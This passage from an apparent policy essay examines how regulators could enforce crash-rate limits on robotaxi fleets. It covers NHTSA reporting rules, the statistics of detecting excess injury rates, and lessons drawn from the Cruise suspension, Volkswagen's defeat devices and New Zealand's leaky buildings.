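| Level 2 crashes whose only trigger is towing | Report in five days | No report |
| Several companies involved in one crash | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |
| Month with nothing to report | Report confirming this | No report |

Most of these changes would matter little to an outcome regulator, since a crash reported four days later can still be included in an annual count. The narrower rule for minor crashes matters more. If a robotaxi stops abruptly at an amber light and the car behind bumps it, causing $800 of damage and no injuries, the company no longer has to report the crash, although a series of such crashes would suggest that the robotaxi's braking surprises other drivers.

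NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the threshold was meant to filter out many crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary one, and that reports of minor damage seldom helped investigators. But nearly half of the injury crashes in Waymo's published figures were rear-end collisions. The amendment therefore removes from the reports some milder collisions of the type that is most common among that fleet's injury crashes.

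From June to the end of 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems. NHTSA says that by July 2026 its contacts with companies under the amended order had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. That is a respectable record for a tool meant to find defects, but it doesn't establish whether any fleet crashes too often.

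### Crashes missing from the count

Companies have to report only the crashes they know about. A robotaxi operator usually learns of a crash at once because it monitors its cars, but the maker of a privately owned Level 2 car may hear nothing unless the owner complains. NHTSA warns that a company with better data may report more crashes simply because it detects more. If a penalty depended on the number of reported crashes, the companies that monitored their cars best would face the greatest risk of being penalised.

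The first report can also be wrong about how badly people were hurt. A company must report allegations without waiting to verify them and must update the report if it receives new information, but it doesn't have to seek that information. If a passenger feels fine at the scene and goes to hospital the next morning, the report may never include the hospital visit.

NHTSA checks for unreported crashes using police reports, news coverage and complaints. In May 2026 it declined to require independent verification of the crash reports it receives, partly because this would delay them. That is sensible when the reports serve as an early warning, because getting them quickly is more useful than having them verified. But a regulator would need to verify the reports before using them to suspend a fleet.

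The maximum penalty for a late, incomplete or false report is $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. A company that hid one crash for a year could therefore be fined about $10 million if someone discovered it.

### Why a count is not a rate

The order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Suppose one company reports 40 injury crashes and another reports 10. If the first drove 40 million miles and the second 4 million, their rates are 1 and 2.5 crashes per million miles, so the second company is more dangerous even though it reported fewer crashes.

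The same difficulty affects comparisons over time. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable ADS crashes a year, compared with an annual pace of roughly 950 in the second half of 2025. If the number did rise that much, the reports would not show whether the cars had become more dangerous or there were just more of them.

Several organisations have asked NHTSA to collect mileage. NHTSA replied that its crash-reporting order is an early-warning mechanism, is not currently designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that it can request mileage when it investigates. Requesting mileage only during investigations works for a defect that causes a few alarming crashes. But if a fleet crashes slightly too often in many ordinary ways, no single report would prompt an investigation, so NHTSA would not request the fleet's mileage.

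The regulator would need mileage broken down by type of road and time of day, with a limit for each, because a fleet can lower its overall crash rate by adding safer miles. For example, a fleet that has had 30 injury crashes in 20 million miles of city driving is 50% over a limit of one per million. If it then drives 10 million miles on empty roads at night without injuring anyone, its rate falls to exactly one, although its city driving is as dangerous as before.

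Consumer Reports also wants crash reports to include more about the circumstances, such as whether the ADS had failed and whether remote staff were assisting. Those details would help explain the crash rate, though they wouldn't change it.

### How long an excess takes to show

Suppose the regulator does have complete reports and accurate mileage. The limit is one injury crash per million miles, about a quarter of the human rate in Waymo's cities, and a fleet's true rate is 1.5 per million. The regulator wants at most a 5% risk of penalising a fleet that is exactly at the limit.

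Over 10 million miles, a fleet at the limit averages 10 injury crashes, but by chance it has 15 or more about 8% of the time. The regulator therefore has to wait for 16 crashes. The dangerous fleet averages 15, so it reaches 16 in fewer than half of cases. The table gives the same calculation for longer distances, treating crashes as independent events.

| Miles driven | Average at the limit | Average for this fleet | Crashes needed to rule out chance | Chance of detecting the excess |
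|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 15 | 16 | 43% |
| 20 million | 20 | 30 | 29 | 60% |
| 30 million | 30 | 45 | 40 | 79% |
| 44 million | 44 | 66 | 56 | 90% |

The fleet must drive 44 million miles before there is a 90% chance of detecting that it exceeds the limit on injury crashes. By then, it has had about 22 more injury crashes than the limit allows. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, covers that distance in 11 weeks. A company with 100 cars running day and night at 25 mph takes two years.

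The table assumes that the regulator chooses the distance beforehand and checks the crash count once. If it checked every week and acted the first time the count seemed too high, it would penalise many more fleets that were within the limit. A running score avoids this. The regulator adds 0.405 for each injury crash and subtracts 0.5 for each million miles. The first number is the natural logarithm of 1.5, the ratio of the two rates, and the second is the difference between the rates.

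If the score reaches 2.9, the regulator concludes that the fleet is over the limit. If it falls to −2.25, the regulator clears the fleet and starts a new count. Each count has roughly the same error risks as the 44-million-mile test, but the regulator can reach a decision on the dangerous fleet after about 24 million miles on average.

None of these methods makes a limit on deaths practical to enforce. At the American average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the fixed-distance test needs about 3.7 billion miles to detect a 50% excess, which is nearly 18 years of driving at 4 million miles a week. Proving a low death rate before deployment also takes an impractical distance.

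### When the software changes first

The fleet in the example may not run the same software for 44 million miles. Suppose it drives a million miles a week and installs a new version every four weeks, so each version has a record of only 4 million miles. A fleet at the limit averages four injury crashes over that distance, and the regulator needs to see nine before it can rule out chance. A version with a true rate of 1.5 injury crashes per million miles has a 15% chance of producing nine or more. The company will usually have replaced such a version before anyone can show that it was too dangerous.

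The regulator could combine the versions, but good results from most of them could then conceal a bad one. If 10 versions average 0.8 injury crashes per million miles and an eleventh averages 3, the fleet will have about 44 crashes in 44 million miles, which is the permitted number. The eleventh version would average 12 crashes in its four weeks, so the regulator would probably catch it by judging it separately. A regulator therefore needs to assess each version alone to find large faults and all versions together to find small, persistent ones.

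Outsiders often can't do the first calculation, because the Standing General Order lets companies claim that the name of the ADS version is confidential.

A company can also argue that a finding against last month's software is out of date. If the regulator accepted this, frequent updates would protect the company from any finding. It would be better to apply the limit to the company's whole fleet and let the company rebut the finding by showing the new version has removed the cause. A fleet can also get worse without an update. In its response to the Department for Transport, the safety charity RoSPA points out that sensors degrade and tyres wear, and asks for maintenance logs.

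### Which crashes to count

The order counts a vehicle as involved in a crash if it hits something or if its steering or braking "contributes or is alleged to contribute" to another vehicle's collision. If a robotaxi brakes suddenly and the car behind swerves into a cyclist, the operator has to report the crash even though the robotaxi touched nobody. NHTSA chose this broad definition so that companies wouldn't have to make subjective judgements about what to report.

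A penalty requires more than allegations, though. Someone has to decide whether the braking contributed to each crash, and the company will contest the crashes where this is unclear. After 44 million miles the dangerous fleet has about 66 injury crashes, and the regulator needs 56 to make its case. If the company persuades it to disregard 11 because other drivers caused them, only about 55 remain, which is too few.

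Counting every crash regardless of fault avoids disputes over blame, and it is fair if the limit comes from human crashes counted the same way. If the regulator removes blameless crashes from the fleet's record but leaves them in the human benchmark, the fleet will look safer than it is. A count that ignores fault is probably the better basis for opening an inquiry, but the regulator would still have to find out what the ADS did wrong before imposing a severe penalty, if only to know what the company should fix.

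### The Cruise suspension

The Cruise case involved one crash, incomplete evidence and a severe penalty. California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October 2023, three weeks after one of the company's robotaxis dragged a pedestrian. The DMV considered the cars unsafe and said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

Cruise then halted its driverless service nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete reports under the Standing General Order, separate from the later criminal fine. Under the settlement, Cruise also had to report its mileage and software updates, which the order does not require. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

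A single crash could hardly have established a crash rate, and the suspension didn't depend on one. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates are involved in a crash with a serious injury about once every 5 million miles, so a fleet at least as safe as they are would also have one occasionally. The DMV had better grounds for the suspension in the missing evidence and the dragging, which was a specific fault that could be corrected. An outcome standard relies on all of a company's reports, and a regulator has little reason to trust the others once the company has left something important out of one.

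A company that expects one bad crash to close its business may be tempted to conceal details of that crash. A regulator that can only choose between a small fine and a complete shutdown may also wait too long to act, because a shutdown is hard to justify until the evidence is overwhelming. Regulators can address these problems by punishing concealment much more severely than the crash itself, and by having several restrictions milder than a shutdown available for a poor safety record.

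### Volkswagen and the truck engines

Regulators in other fields have decades of experience with rules that set a result and leave the method open. Coglianese argues that such rules can work badly, especially where a regulator can't properly define, measure or monitor performance. The best-known example is a limit on exhaust pollution.

Volkswagen's diesel cars met the American limit on nitrogen oxides in laboratory tests because their engine software detected the test. On the road, the software let them emit up to 40 times that limit. The deception lasted nearly seven years. According to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, it came to light only because a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two of the cars on the road.

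In the 1990s, the Environmental Protection Agency required heavy truck engines to pass a test at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, describe how manufacturers programmed the engines to pass the test and then switch to a more powerful, dirtier mode during long drives. The trucks emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers denied installing illegal devices and settled for $83 million.

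For autonomous vehicles, the risk that software will detect a test and behave differently during it applies mainly to track tests. A limit on injury crashes is harder to cheat this way because every mile on the road counts, so there is no separate test to detect. An injured person may also go to the police or a lawyer, regardless of what the company reports.

Robotaxi regulators depend on company data, as Volkswagen's regulators did. Volkswagen had learned to control the measurement its regulators trusted, and a robotaxi company controls the logs, the mileage and the first account of most crashes. An independent comparison of the company's reports with police, hospital and insurance records would serve the same purpose as the road test that exposed Volkswagen. Testing two cars was enough in that case because every car of the same type had the same software. A sample of a few hundred crashes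 from outside records might also be enough to reveal systematic under-reporting.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

In 1991 New Zealand replaced detailed building codes with a law that specified how buildings had to perform and let builders choose the method. Builders began putting up Mediterranean-style houses with continuous outer cladding, untreated timber frames and no cavity for water to drain through. Rain got through the cladding and rotted the frames. According to estimates cited in *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012), the problem affected between 22,000 and 89,000 homes and created liabilities of NZ$11.3 billion.

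Several decisions together caused this. Builders and officials accepted the house style and the untreated timber at different times and for different reasons, and each change removed one of the defences that had kept older houses dry. Local authorities approved the designs, perhaps without enough expertise, and buyers took the approval to mean that a house was weathertight. People in the industry had done little physical testing of the new methods, and most were slow to accept the early signs of failure.

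When owners claimed compensation, many of the builders' companies no longer existed. The law made each responsible party liable for the whole loss, so local authorities ended up paying most of the bill. Central government later subsidised repairs for owners who gave up any claims against it or their local authority. A 2004 law made the rules more prescriptive. Mumford's *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* (2010) describes the new system as still performance-based, but more conservative.

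Zuccollo and Hensen doubt that the 1991 law was a failure overall. They cite an estimate that its net cost was about NZ$1.4 billion in 1991 terms, which a 1.8% annual gain in building productivity would have offset. They think the law's main flaw was that it had no plan for large losses concentrated on a few people. Those people had strong reasons to campaign, and politicians changed the law under pressure. Cruise's sudden suspension suggests that rules for autonomous vehicles could face similar pressure after one shocking crash.

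Small changes can also combine in vehicles as they did in houses. A company might fit a cheaper camera, shorten the following distance and expand into a rainier city, and find each change harmless on its own. Together they might leave a car following too closely when its camera can't see well. Delay in detecting failures is less of a problem for vehicles, because a crash is obvious at once, whereas rot can stay hidden for years. Outcome monitoring should therefore work better for vehicles than it did for houses, as long as somebody examines the early crashes.

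### What a single target leaves out

*On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (Coglianese, The Regulatory Review, 2017) lists four problems with outcome standards: fraud, "teaching to the test", conflict and tunnel vision. Conflict arises because firms and campaigners still fight over where to set the limit. Tunnel vision occurs when a rule achieves its goal at the expense of something else people value.

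American regulators once required medicine containers that children couldn't open. Many adults couldn't open them easily either, so they left the lids off, which increased the risk of poisoning. Early airbags passed a test with dummies the size of an average man but endangered children and smaller adults. In both cases, regulators later added a requirement for what they had missed.

A robotaxi company could meet a limit on injury crashes by driving so slowly that it delays ambulances, or by refusing trips to neighbourhoods with many pedestrians. Neither problem would appear in its crash rate. A regulator can add a limit for each problem, but it has to anticipate the problem first, and each added limit makes the outcome standard more like the detailed rulebook its supporters wanted to avoid.

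Coglianese doesn't conclude that governments should give up performance standards, and acknowledges that other kinds of rule can have the same problems. Many of the examples concern products tested before sale, so they are stronger evidence against relying on one test than against counting injuries on the road.

### Warnings before anyone is hurt

One way to shorten the long wait for crash data is to count events that come before crashes. RoSPA suggests using the vehicles' sensor logs to find emergency braking and close passes to pedestrians and cyclists. If such events were 50 times as common as injury crashes, and just as independent of one another, a 50% increase in their rate could be detected after less than a million miles, instead of the 44 million needed for injury crashes.

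Hard braking is an ambiguous signal, however. An update that makes a car brake earlier for pedestrians may cause more hard stops but fewer injuries. If the regulator penalised hard braking, an engineer could lower the count by making the car brake more gently, even when it should brake hard. These measures are therefore much better used as a reason to ask questions than as limits.

NHTSA has declined to require reports of near misses because of the burden. It estimates that each crash report takes two hours to complete. At 50 near misses for every reportable ADS crash, individual reports would take about 540,000 hours a year, compared with about 19,000 for the whole reporting system now. Automatically compiled near-miss totals for each software version would take far less work, and the regulator could request details of a sample.

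### Permits that can shrink

A staged permit gives the regulator options between a warning and a shutdown. NHTSA has begun to use a version of this for vehicles that need an exemption from federal standards, such as those without a steering wheel. Since June 2025 it has been able to put the operating conditions in a separate authorisation, which it can change without reconsidering the whole exemption. NHTSA presents this mainly as a way for companies to expand as their technology improves, but it also says the terms may have to change when safety problems arise.

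A regulator could use the running score to decide when to act. At a score of 1, for example, the company would have to explain its recent crashes and hand over records. At 2 it could add no more cars, and at 2.9 it would have to reduce the fleet or stop driving on the roads where most of its crashes occurred. Fleets that comply with the limit would fairly often reach 1 by chance, so the first step has to be mild.

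This federal power doesn't apply to cars that need no exemption. For those, NHTSA would still need to find a defect, or a state would have to act through its own permits.

### Liability and insurance

Liability requires no limit on crash rates and no statistical test. An injured person can claim after the first crash, and the company pays more if it injures more people. If each injury crash cost the company $200,000 (an invented figure), a company whose fleet had 1.5 injury crashes per million miles instead of one would pay an extra $100,000 per million miles, or 10 cents a mile. That gives the company a constant reason to improve, but a company trying to expand quickly might accept the extra cost.

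Liability also depends on someone proving a claim and the company still being able to pay. The leaky buildings showed that the company may not be able to. Compulsory insurance would protect victims if a small operator failed, and an insurer that raised premiums after a bad year would put pressure on the company before a regulator could prove anything. A very large company may be able to bear its own losses, and then no outside insurer would examine its record.

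Insurers could also give the regulator data directly. To price a fleet's coverage properly, an insurer needs to know the fleet's claims and mileage, and NHTSA doesn't routinely collect mileage. Companies can settle claims privately, so the public may never hear of them. If insurers had to report the number of claims and insured miles for each fleet, without naming the claimants, a regulator could check a company's crash reports against those figures. Insurers have a reason to keep the figures accurate because they lose money when they get them wrong.
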